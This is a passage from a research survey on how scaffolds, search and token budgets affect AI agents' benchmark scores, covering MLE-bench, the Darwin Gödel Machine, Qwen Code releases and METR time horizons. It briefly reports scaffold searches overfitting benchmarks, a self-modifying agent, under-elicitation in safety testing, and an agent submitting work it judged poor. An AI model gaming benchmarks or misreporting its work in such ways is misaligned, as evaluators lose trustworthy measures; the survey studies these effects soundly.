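MLE-bench, a benchmark from 2024, avoids most of these difficulties. It has 75 tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. In each task, the agent trains a model on the supplied data and submits predictions. It earns a medal if it would have placed high enough on the human leaderboard. Every candidate solution is a program, so returning to an earlier state mostly means running an earlier program. The agent can also score each candidate on labelled data that it sets aside for validation.

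In the benchmark's first experiments, GPT-4o ran in three scaffolds and scored highest in AIDE, which uses tree search. AIDE prompts the model through a few fixed operations. "Draft" is a prompt to write a new program, "Debug" to repair one, and "Improve" to make exactly one measurable change to a working program. The search is greedy, so AIDE always applies "Improve" to the program with the best validation score.

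AIDE's lead could come from the tree or from these operations. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) varied the two separately, mostly with DeepSeek R1 on MLE-bench Lite, a 22-task subset. It first kept AIDE's operations and replaced greedy search with Monte Carlo tree search or an evolutionary method, which keeps a population of programs and can combine two of them. Neither brought a significant gain, so the operations were the bottleneck.

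They then rewrote the operations. The new prompts asked for simple programs at first and more complex ones later. The model saw only closely related attempts when drafting or improving a program, and the whole chain of earlier repairs when debugging. With these operations, the choice of search method began to matter, and the best combination raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%. Some of this gain may come from extra thinking, since the new prompts also encouraged the model to reason and roughly doubled its output.

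Ordinary engineering had at least as large an effect. AIDE scored 10.7 points above its published result when Toledo and colleagues ran it in their own software, and a later version of that software raised the best agents' scores to 55%. This makes leaderboard comparisons hard to trust. *MARS* (2026) reports that, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, AIDE wins medals in 17.8% of attempts and the scaffold Leeroo in 40.0%. The AIDE figure comes from the *MARS* team's own runs and the Leeroo figure from the official leaderboard, so the 22-point gap may partly reflect differences in software and hardware. AIDE also failed to produce a valid submission in 44% of its attempts in the *MARS* runs.

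### Choosing by an unreliable score

A search can find a good solution and still submit a worse one. Toledo and colleagues calculated that choosing the final program by its hidden test score, instead of its validation score, would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. Real agents can't see the test score, but the gap shows how much errors in the value estimate lower the medal rate.

The gap could arise because the search gradually overfits its programs to the validation data. It could also come from noise. If 100 programs are equally good and their scores contain random error, the one with the highest score ranks first by luck.

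*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) favours noisy scoring over overfitting as the explanation. Earlier agents scored their own programs, so a bug or a lucky split of the data could inflate a score. AIRA2 scores programs in a separate container, always on the same data, and hides the labels from the agent. It uses 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final program. With this setup, performance kept improving over 72 hours, whereas overfitting would tend to make it fall.

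Noise also complicates the finding about search methods. If scores are unreliable, even a better method for choosing which program to extend works from bad information, so all methods look alike. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, make this criticism of its finding. Their own agent beat 81.5% of human entrants on average after 24 hours, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier system. But it used eight GPUs, and the other systems' figures are published results with different models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of search alone.

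### Tree search around a coding agent

AIDE's operations date from when the model wrote a whole program in reply to one prompt and the scaffold ran it. A current coding agent can inspect the data, run its code and fix errors within one session. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested whether such an agent still benefits from search. They rebuilt the common designs in one codebase and ran most of their tests with the open model GLM 5.2 on 29 MLE-bench competitions.

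The first comparison was between two setups. In one, the model wrote a program in a single reply and received the error message if the program failed. In the other, it had a shell and files. Access to the shell and files made the largest difference of anything tested, and it helped the smaller Gemma 4 as well as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

Next, they chained sessions for 24 hours under four rules. Each new session continued from the latest solution, the best one, or one chosen by a formula like the one above, or it started from scratch. No two rules differed significantly. The largest gap, 2.7 percentile points, was between the formula and starting from scratch (a solution's percentile is the share of human entrants it beats). The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 6.6, so a modest benefit from search remains possible.

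They then removed the search program. Their agent, Malena, works in one session for the full 24 hours, and the scaffold only prompts it to continue whenever it stops. It won significantly more medals than any of the four rules. Its average percentile was also higher, but not significantly so compared with the formula or with continuing from the best solution.

Malena was also better at choosing its final submission. Its choice was 1.9 percentile points below the best solution it had found, compared with 6.8 points when every session started from scratch. Brilliantov and colleagues think this is because a single session keeps using the same validation code, which makes its scores comparable.

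They also tried adding more agents, on 14 of the harder competitions:

| Version of Malena | Medal rate | Percentile of chosen submission | Percentile of best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| One session that can delegate to sub-agents | 45.2% | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Three parallel sessions | 52.4% | 67.8 | 71.8 |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 33.3% | 58.9 | 68.6 |

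The sessions that exchanged messages found solutions almost as good as the single session's, but the submissions they chose were 9.7 percentile points worse than their best ones. Their low medal rate therefore comes mostly from poor selection.

### Malena against published scaffolds

Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published scaffolds with the same models, hardware and time. One was MLEvolve, which searches a graph of programs and by default takes up to 500 steps on three parallel branches (*MLEvolve*, 2026). Another was the system from *ScienceFlow* (2026), which switches to a new idea when progress stalls. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of attempts, while the best published scaffold won them in 47.1%. None of the four was significantly better than Malena with any of the strong models.

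The results were closer on NatureBench, a set of scientific research tasks. With Kimi K3, Malena beat the best published result on 26.7% of tasks, and AiScientist, a scaffold that coordinates several agent sessions, did so on 27.1%. Brilliantov and colleagues built Malena, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the other scaffolds, though they fixed bugs in those scaffolds and tried different settings for them.

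The run records suggest why the extra search didn't help. Malena did search, but the model directed the search. It typically built one complete pipeline and spent the rest of the run modifying it, reusing trained models and code. It kept trying unusual techniques and moved towards combining models near the end.

This supports the view that strong models now do the planning that scaffolds used to impose. Guo and colleagues describe a wider trend of developers training models to plan, check their work and recover from errors themselves. The smaller Gemma 4 31B also fits the pattern, since it scored higher with MLEvolve than with Malena, although the difference could be due to chance. But nobody varied the training while holding everything else fixed, so the explanation is plausible, not proven.

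A single session can cost more. With GLM 5.2, Malena's model calls cost $12.12 per run, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist, because Malena keeps rereading one growing conversation. Renting the GPU for 24 hours adds $24 to $85 for either scaffold, so Malena's total is about 12% to 39% higher. The comparison gave both scaffolds equal time, and Malena's advantage might be smaller at equal cost.

Tree search may still be useful when improvements are hard to find. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, and a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree-search agent. Greedy search tended to do better when many changes brought an improvement, and broader search when few did. An agent that switched to broader search once progress stalled beat all six. The earlier *FML-bench* (2025) had found that more varied exploration correlated with better results, but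 the 2026 study found no significant link between the variety of solutions and the final score.

### Whether a model can absorb the search

If models can learn to search, developers might train a model on a scaffold's records and then do without the scaffold. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, using very small models that they could train from scratch. Their teacher was a base model running in a scaffold. They trained a student model, the same size as the base model, to write out the teacher's whole search by itself.

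One task was to write a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, with every bracket closed correctly. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, played on a five-by-five grid. Each task also had a shifted version. The bracket task used different bracket frequencies than in training, and Sokoban used longer puzzles.

One scaffold used a verifier to control backtracking. Let $V(s)$ be the chance that the base model will finish correctly from state $s$, and $V(s,a)$ the chance after it takes step $a$. The scaffold backtracks with probability

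$$\max\left(\varepsilon,\ 1-\frac{V(s,a)}{V(s)}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small minimum. If a step lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2, the scaffold backtracks 75% of the time. If the step raises the chance, the scaffold almost always keeps it.

The other scaffold solved Sokoban puzzles with A* search, a standard method for finding short paths. A* repeatedly extends the position with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated distance left. Here it considered only the two moves the model rated highest. This teacher solved 99% of the ordinary puzzles and 98% of the shifted ones.

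The student models did not match their teachers. Those trained from scratch on the records did worse than the base model without a scaffold, while those that started as copies of the base model performed about as well as it did. Twenty times as many records and longer training barely helped.

Part of the gap may come from the verifier. In one version of the backtracking experiment, the verifier estimated $V$ from 1,000 trial completions during testing but from only one when producing the training records. The student therefore learned from a much noisier search than the one it was compared with. But the gap also appeared with a trained verifier and with A* search, so noisy records can't be the whole explanation.

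Gai and colleagues found several changes that narrowed the gap:

- **A larger student.** In Sokoban, the largest students overtook the backtracking teacher. With A* search, the gap fell from 65 points to 13, but no student caught up.
- **A simpler scaffold.** When the scaffold just deleted the last four brackets after an error, the best student reached 97.0% on ordinary strings, compared with 99.6% for a teacher with a perfect verifier. On the shifted strings, the best student reached only 68.0%, against the teacher's 87.3%.
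- **Longer written reasoning.** On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a model matched the scaffold once it had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps.

The paper explains why size and length matter with a theorem about finding whether any path leads from one given point to another in a network of one-way links. The model only has to determine whether a single link exists. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached and queries the model about links to new ones until it finds the target or has no links left to check. With $N$ points, this takes at most $N^2$ queries.

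Without the scaffold, the model has to answer from the whole network at once. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, does a fixed number of rounds of computation for each token it writes, one per layer. Long paths need more rounds than that. Short written reasoning doesn't solve the problem if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input size $n$. With an alphabet of $A$ symbols and a constant $c$, the number of possible texts is

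$$A^{c\log_2 n} = n^{c\log_2 A}$$

This grows slowly enough for a circuit of manageable size to check all the texts in parallel, so such reasoning adds no fundamental power. So if a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory ($\mathsf{NL} \not\subseteq \mathsf{TC}^0$) is true, no model of this kind can answer correctly for every network. The theorem doesn't apply to models that write long reasoning, as many current ones do, and it doesn't rule out a limited model being right on most of the networks it is given in practice.

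The same pattern appeared with a real language model on competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of the problems in one attempt. A scaffold that merged many attempts in a tree reached 43.6% with 85 calls per problem, while the student levelled off near 36%. A 4-billion-parameter student closed the gap, but that may be because a larger model is better at mathematics, not because it learned the search.

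A small scaffold may add nothing to a stronger model's score. Trees of five to seven calls brought no clear gain for QED-Nano, a model trained to write mathematical proofs. A tree of 40 calls did bring a clear gain, but its full record was about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the context window available for training a student model.

These results are consistent with Malena's success. Malena runs on a large model that can write at length, and it has a shell to run programs and files to store its progress. Unlike the students, it doesn't have to fit the whole search into one short answer. Training can therefore replace much of a hand-written search program when the model keeps its tools and can write at length. A developer who trains a model of the same size to give short answers without the scaffold will probably keep only part of the gain.

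## Scaffolds improved by automated search and by successive releases

The previous section covered searches for a better solution to one task. A search can also be used to find a better scaffold, by changing its code, testing each version and building on the good ones. Software companies do something similar by hand when they release new versions of a coding agent. Two studies each followed one scaffold through many versions with the model fixed. An automated search raised the score on SWE-bench Verified tasks from 20% to 50% in one study, while 35 releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code brought no significant gain in the other.

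### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Because nobody can prove this about a real agent, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used benchmark tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a deliberately simple scaffold, with a shell and an editor that could only show or overwrite a whole file.

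Each cycle starts by picking a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and writes a GitHub issue describing one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to its own code, and the resulting agent attempts some benchmark tasks. The new agent joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

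The chance of choosing agent $i$ as a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score between 0 and 1 and $n_i$ is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that scores 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

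To save money, Zhang and colleagues tested most agents on few tasks. Every new agent attempted 10 tasks from Verified, and those that could still edit code attempted 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive attempted another 140.

They also ran the search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. There o3-mini did the exercises, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still rewrote the scaffold. The table gives the best scores after 80 cycles, along with those of three simpler versions of the search:

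| Version of the search | SWE-bench Verified tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The archive matters because one bad change can spoil everything built on it. But the search still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench when the starting agent wrote every change, so most of the gain didn't require an agent that gets better at modifying itself. The full run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. Part of the extra money paid for more candidates, since 51.3% of the full method's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in each of the other two versions.

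### What the search discovered

The best SWE-bench agent had a better editor, which could show selected lines and replace a string instead of a whole file. It tried again if its patch was empty or changed only tests. Other changes made the agent attempt a task several times, take earlier attempts into account and have a model choose the best result. Each change built on earlier ones, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

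These are all familiar designs. Anthropic had already chosen string replacement for the same model, and its own simple scaffold scored 49.0% on the full benchmark. OpenHands, a hand-designed scaffold, solved 51.0% of the 200 tasks used in the search, two more tasks than the discovered agent. The search raised a weak scaffold to the level of good existing ones but did not surpass them.

Scores in the full run had not clearly levelled off. When the starting agent wrote every change, the gains came early and then tapered off. In the full run, cycle 56 produced an agent that scored below its parent, but a descendant of that agent later beat all earlier agents. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would continue to improve.

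They also tested the discovered scaffolds with models and benchmarks that the search had not used:

| Search used | Tested on | Starting scaffold | Discovered scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 |
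| Polyglot | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

The third row is the best evidence that the SWE-bench search found improvements that also work on other tasks. Its scaffold gained nearly as much on Polyglot as the scaffold from the Polyglot search, which raised the full-benchmark score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Overfitting was a risk because o1 saw the hidden tests of failed tasks when it proposed improvements, though the agents never saw them while solving a task. Zhang and colleagues also read the logs and changes and found no memorised answers.

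The paper describes the last two rows as further evidence of generality, but gains of about one point hardly support that. The Polyglot search seems to have fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so a crude editing tool does less harm there to a model that otherwise works well.

Later systems changed how the search works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how whole lines of descendants perform, and that Live-SWE-agent modifies its own tools while it works on a task.

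### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

Qwen Code is a command-line coding agent that Alibaba adapted from Google's Gemini CLI for its own Qwen models. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. They hosted the model themselves so nobody could update it unnoticed. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with ten minutes per attempt.

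The releases resolved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with scores ranging from 23% to 39%. The early version 0.0.14 scored highest, and scores showed no significant trend over time (*p* = 0.23). Token use rose significantly, from an average of about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones, a 71% increase that is rounded up to "nearly double" in the paper's abstract.

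Ben Sghaier and colleagues trace the rise to an 8% longer opening prompt and 18% more model calls per task. Since the model rereads the conversation at every call, 18% more calls would mean roughly 39% more text if each call added the same amount. The rest may come from longer tool outputs. Version 0.1.5, for example, rewrote the search tools and changed how the scaffold presents tool output. Token use rose 52% from the previous release, while the resolve rate stayed at 26%. Every change in that release had passed the project's automated checks, which tested whether the software worked but not how well the agent did.

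Token use alone is a poor guide to a release's quality. Version 0.3.0 used 131% more tokens than the release before it, but the resolve rate rose from 26% to 33%. Across all 35 releases, those with more new features tended to score higher and cost more. Changes to context management and to the code that communicates with the model most often accompanied a decline.

Some of the developers' work, such as translating the interface and adding output formats, had aims that SWE-bench doesn't measure, so the flat trend doesn't mean that the work was wasted. The ten-minute limit may also have lowered the scores of later releases, which made more calls. The releases were tested with only one fairly small model, so the results don't show whether a stronger one would have benefited from the newer features.

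### The gain from picking a lucky version

As with the machine-learning programs in the previous section, the best of many equally good scaffolds can win by luck. The Qwen Code study provides the numbers to estimate how much this adds to the winner's score. Two attempts by the same release on the same task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time. The standard deviation of a score on 50 tasks due to this randomness is therefore

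$$\sqrt{\frac{0.123}{2\times 50}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points for one run and 2.5 points for the average of two. With that much noise, 35 equally good releases would span about 10 points on average, and the best would beat the average by about 5.

The actual span was 16 points, so some releases probably did differ. But Ben Sghaier and colleagues go too far in saying that agreement between runs rules out randomness as an explanation for the fluctuations. A developer who picked version 0.0.14 for its 39% score would probably get a lower score on a rerun.

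The same calculation suggests that luck explains little of the Darwin Gödel Machine's result on SWE-bench. About 41 of its agents worked. If they had all been equally good and equally consistent, the best score among them on 200 tasks would be about 4 points above average, but the actual gain was 30 points. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, luck could add 7 or 8 points. When Zhang and colleagues tested the winning agent on the full Polyglot benchmark, its score fell by 7.3 points, from 38.0% to 30.7%, while the starting agent's score hardly changed.

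### Fitting the scaffold to the benchmark

A search can also write features of the benchmark into the scaffold. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found an extreme case in ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The search began with a scaffold for a model of 0.8 billion parameters and ended with a 503-line program that solved every training task without ever calling the model. The program contained fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning objects, and a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found.

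To measure this effect, Ding and colleagues compare four scores. $S_0$ is the starting scaffold's score and $S_1$ the final scaffold's. $S_{\text{more}}$ is the starting scaffold's score when it may use as much computation as the final one, for example through extra attempts. $S_{\text{clean}}$ is the final scaffold's score after the removal of any shortcuts that an AI agent and a human reviewer have identified. The gain then splits into three parts:

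$$S_1-S_0 = \underbrace{(S_1-S_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{(S_{\text{more}}-S_0)}_{\text{extra computation}}+\underbrace{(S_{\text{clean}}-S_{\text{more}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

In the 21 combinations of search method, model and benchmark with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of it on average and extra computation for 14%. Most of the overfitting occurred in ALFWorld and a mathematics benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Ding and colleagues found few shortcuts, but many of the gains still didn't last:

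| Search method | Model | Gain on the search tasks, in points | Worse than the start on new tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33.3 | No |
| Meta-Harness | Qwen3-4B | 27.1 | No |
| Meta-Harness | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 12.5 | Yes |
| Meta-Harness | Qwen3.6-27B | 8.3 | Yes |
| SkillOpt | Qwen3-4B | 10.4 | No |
| SkillOpt | Qwen3.6-27B | 0 | |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | |

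In the two cases that did worse on new tasks, the analysis had assigned the whole gain to the remainder, the part that might generalise. Inspecting a scaffold for shortcuts therefore cannot replace testing it on held-out tasks, which the search does not use.

Many earlier searches lacked that check. *TransHarness* (2026) notes that Meta-Harness searched for scaffolds and evaluated them on the same Terminal-Bench tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses a better design, searching on 50 Verified tasks and scoring separately on the other 450. Such a split can also show when to stop searching. In *EMHO* (2026), which optimises scaffolds for robot-like agents, several runs kept improving or held steady on the search tasks while their scores on new tasks levelled off or fell.

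### Strong models and mature scaffolds

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with strong models in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They ran an automated search for better scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The improvements generalised poorly to tasks that the search had not used.

They also compared the search with repeated sampling at the same budget of five attempts per task. Without access to the tests, letting the model choose among its five attempts raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while five rounds of scaffold search lowered it from 68.2% to 67.4%. With access to the tests, at least one of five attempts succeeded on 82.0% of tasks with the unchanged scaffold and on 79.0% during the search. Much of the apparent gain from a search may therefore come from attempting the same tasks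 repeatedly.

A mature scaffold leaves less for automated search to improve. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a search that began with Claude Code and the model LongCat-2.0. After four rounds, the average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used in the search and by 0.06 on related tasks. With GPT-5.5 the gain was 0.03, and unrelated kinds of task showed no clear gain. *TransHarness* cites a benchmark in which a simple scaffold, even after automated search, scored lower than OpenCode with the same model on held-out tasks.

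This is probably the main reason the Darwin Gödel Machine gained so much and Qwen Code so little. The machine started with an editor that couldn't change individual lines, while Qwen Code inherited working tools from Gemini CLI. The machine also selected its winner by benchmark score, whereas Qwen Code's developers released versions for many reasons and the study counted them all. The model's strength matters too. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) found that a scaffold developed with GPT-5.4 helped models more when they had more room to improve, and suggests that stronger models can work out the same coordination for themselves.

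Some gains carry over to another model. *AutoSaddler* (2026) optimised a scaffold with Claude Opus 4.6, then tested it with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 on held-out tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants. Haiku's average score over three runs was 35.6% with this scaffold, 30.0% with the default scaffold and 30.2% with one from Meta-Harness.

Automated search can also produce larger gains in games. On ARC-AGI-3, Wang and colleagues let the agent revise its scaffold separately for each game, and it scored 80% higher than when it spent the same budget refining its play in a fixed scaffold. The games give detailed feedback and leave plenty of room for improvement. But the agent revised each scaffold as part of solving one game, so this result doesn't show that the revised scaffold would help with another.

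## METR's time horizons: how much elicitation effort matters

A model tested in a poor scaffold looks less capable than it is, a problem safety evaluators call under-elicitation. Its developer may then release it with too few safeguards, and someone with a better scaffold can later bring out the abilities the test missed. METR, the organisation that had maintainers review agents' patches, has checked whether under-elicitation affects its best-known measurement, the time horizon.

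### The 50% time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task on which it has an even chance of success. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the model spends working. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation now produces it. There are more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires skilled people to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the predicted chance of success is

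$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and $\beta=1$, the agent succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

The odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$, so a scaffold that multiplies the odds by $r$ on every task multiplies the horizon by $r^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, the odds ratios of 1.3 to 2.1 found between scaffolds on SWE-bench would make the horizon 1.3 to 2.1 times as long. The effect would be larger if the curve were flatter, with $\beta$ below 1.

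### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR runs most of its measurements in two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the basic loop described earlier. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before each action, several actors propose the next action in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. Triframe therefore selects among single actions, whereas the methods in the section on repeated sampling select among whole attempts.

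Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex than METR has put into its own scaffolds, so readers of METR's results have wondered whether those products would produce longer horizons. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and preliminary runs suggested that these were the better of its two scaffolds for each model. In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR compared those results with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex in *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex*.

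Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated editing tool. Claude Code's main agent is also a loop, but it can start subagents to search code or plan. Both have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Jurkovic changed both slightly to show the agent how many tokens it had left and to retry calls that timed out.

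Neither native scaffold did significantly better. Claude Code produced a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex produced a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Each bootstrap sample is drawn at random from the existing results, with replacement, so it repeats some results and omits others. Comparing the horizons across many samples helps show whether a lead depends on a few lucky results, because such a lead disappears in many of them.

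A share of 50.7% is practically an even split, so the data don't show whether Claude Code or ReAct is better for Opus 4.5. Triframe beat Codex in about 85% of samples, which somewhat favors Triframe but is well below the 97.5% that a conventional two-sided test would need. These percentages measure how consistently one scaffold led, not how large its lead was.

They also don't show that the scaffolds are equally good, because time horizon estimates are very noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Part of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for both scaffolds, so a comparison between them can be more precise than the interval suggests. But Jurkovic's test could still have missed a moderate advantage for either scaffold.

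Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt and GPT-5 had 16 million, in every scaffold. Jurkovic checked whether this was enough by plotting each agent's score against the tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so Jurkovic measured that agent again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

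Jurkovic also read runs on tasks where the native scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, had done much worse than METR's. In some, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so Jurkovic rescored those runs. Because he looked only for faults that had hurt Claude Code and Codex, any bias this introduced was in their favour, but they still did not outperform METR's scaffolds.

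The records also contained some odd behaviour. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report to a nonexistent user, for example offering to commit its changes. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In a task that limited the number of queries to a function, it several times used most of them in an automated script without printing the results.

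Jurkovic thinks some extra prompting, for instance to discourage giving up early, could moderately improve both native scaffolds. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might also work better in Codex than GPT-5 does, though Jurkovic doubts it would more than double the horizon. METR also found no major improvement over its own scaffolds in earlier trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 in Claude Code, and of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex.

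One likely reason is that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work along the way, while METR's agents work alone. The gain from a new scaffold also depends on the one it replaces. Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher on the original CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with its previous scaffold, which had known weaknesses. METR, by contrast, first tries each model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes obvious faults.

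METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller studies, has no later scaffold comparison up to mid-November 2026. METR's newest work has changed the tasks instead. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest capability results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding.

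### Training and scaffolding in 2024

An earlier experiment compared the effect of scaffolding with that of training. METR (2024) ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy agent tasks, with 500,000 tokens per task. It first kept a basic scaffold and used successive versions of the model, then kept the last version and improved the scaffold:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
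| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

Post-training is what a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text, such as teaching it to follow instructions. METR found that OpenAI's post-training added 26 points to GPT-4's score, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's scaffold work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Post-training multiplied GPT-4's odds of success by about 8, and the scaffold work multiplied them by about 1.4.

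METR's best scaffold had extra tools and a second copy of the model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions. At every step, this copy chose among eight possible actions, much as Triframe's raters do. METR concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable if its developer has already trained it well for agent work. However, a scaffold can easily make a model perform worse. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

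Both differences are rough estimates. METR spent only a day or two trying to improve the untrained version's results, and a better prompt would have narrowed the 26-point gap. METR also picked tasks on which it expected these agents to perform differently, which may exaggerate both differences.

### A larger scaffold effect on GAIA

An independent test of newer models found that the scaffold can still matter a lot. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose tasks involve browsing, reading files and running code. Of the three scaffolds tested, the first was ReAct, the second wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace modelled the third loosely on Triframe, though it works differently.

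On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in ReAct. This figure excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault, most of them in the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures reduces the largest gap between Opus's scaffolds to 14 points. Some of the crashed runs would probably have succeeded, so the real gap may lie between the two figures. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the same questions was only 6 points.

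Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but among the three Claude models, the strongest gained the most from the planning scaffolds on the harder questions. The test doesn't show that planning caused the gain, because ReAct had different tools from the other scaffolds, with a web browser instead of web search. Starace also switched off private reasoning for every model, which may have made planning more helpful. Even so, the result suggests that METR's finding of little difference may not apply to other tasks.

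### Budget as part of elicitation

A scaffold also limits how many tokens a run can use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular studied this limit in cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did.

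In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

Other subjects respond differently. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual in one ReAct-style scaffold with compaction. The table shows the average gain from going beyond the largest budget in common use. The last column divides the gain by the number of times the budget doubled:

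| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
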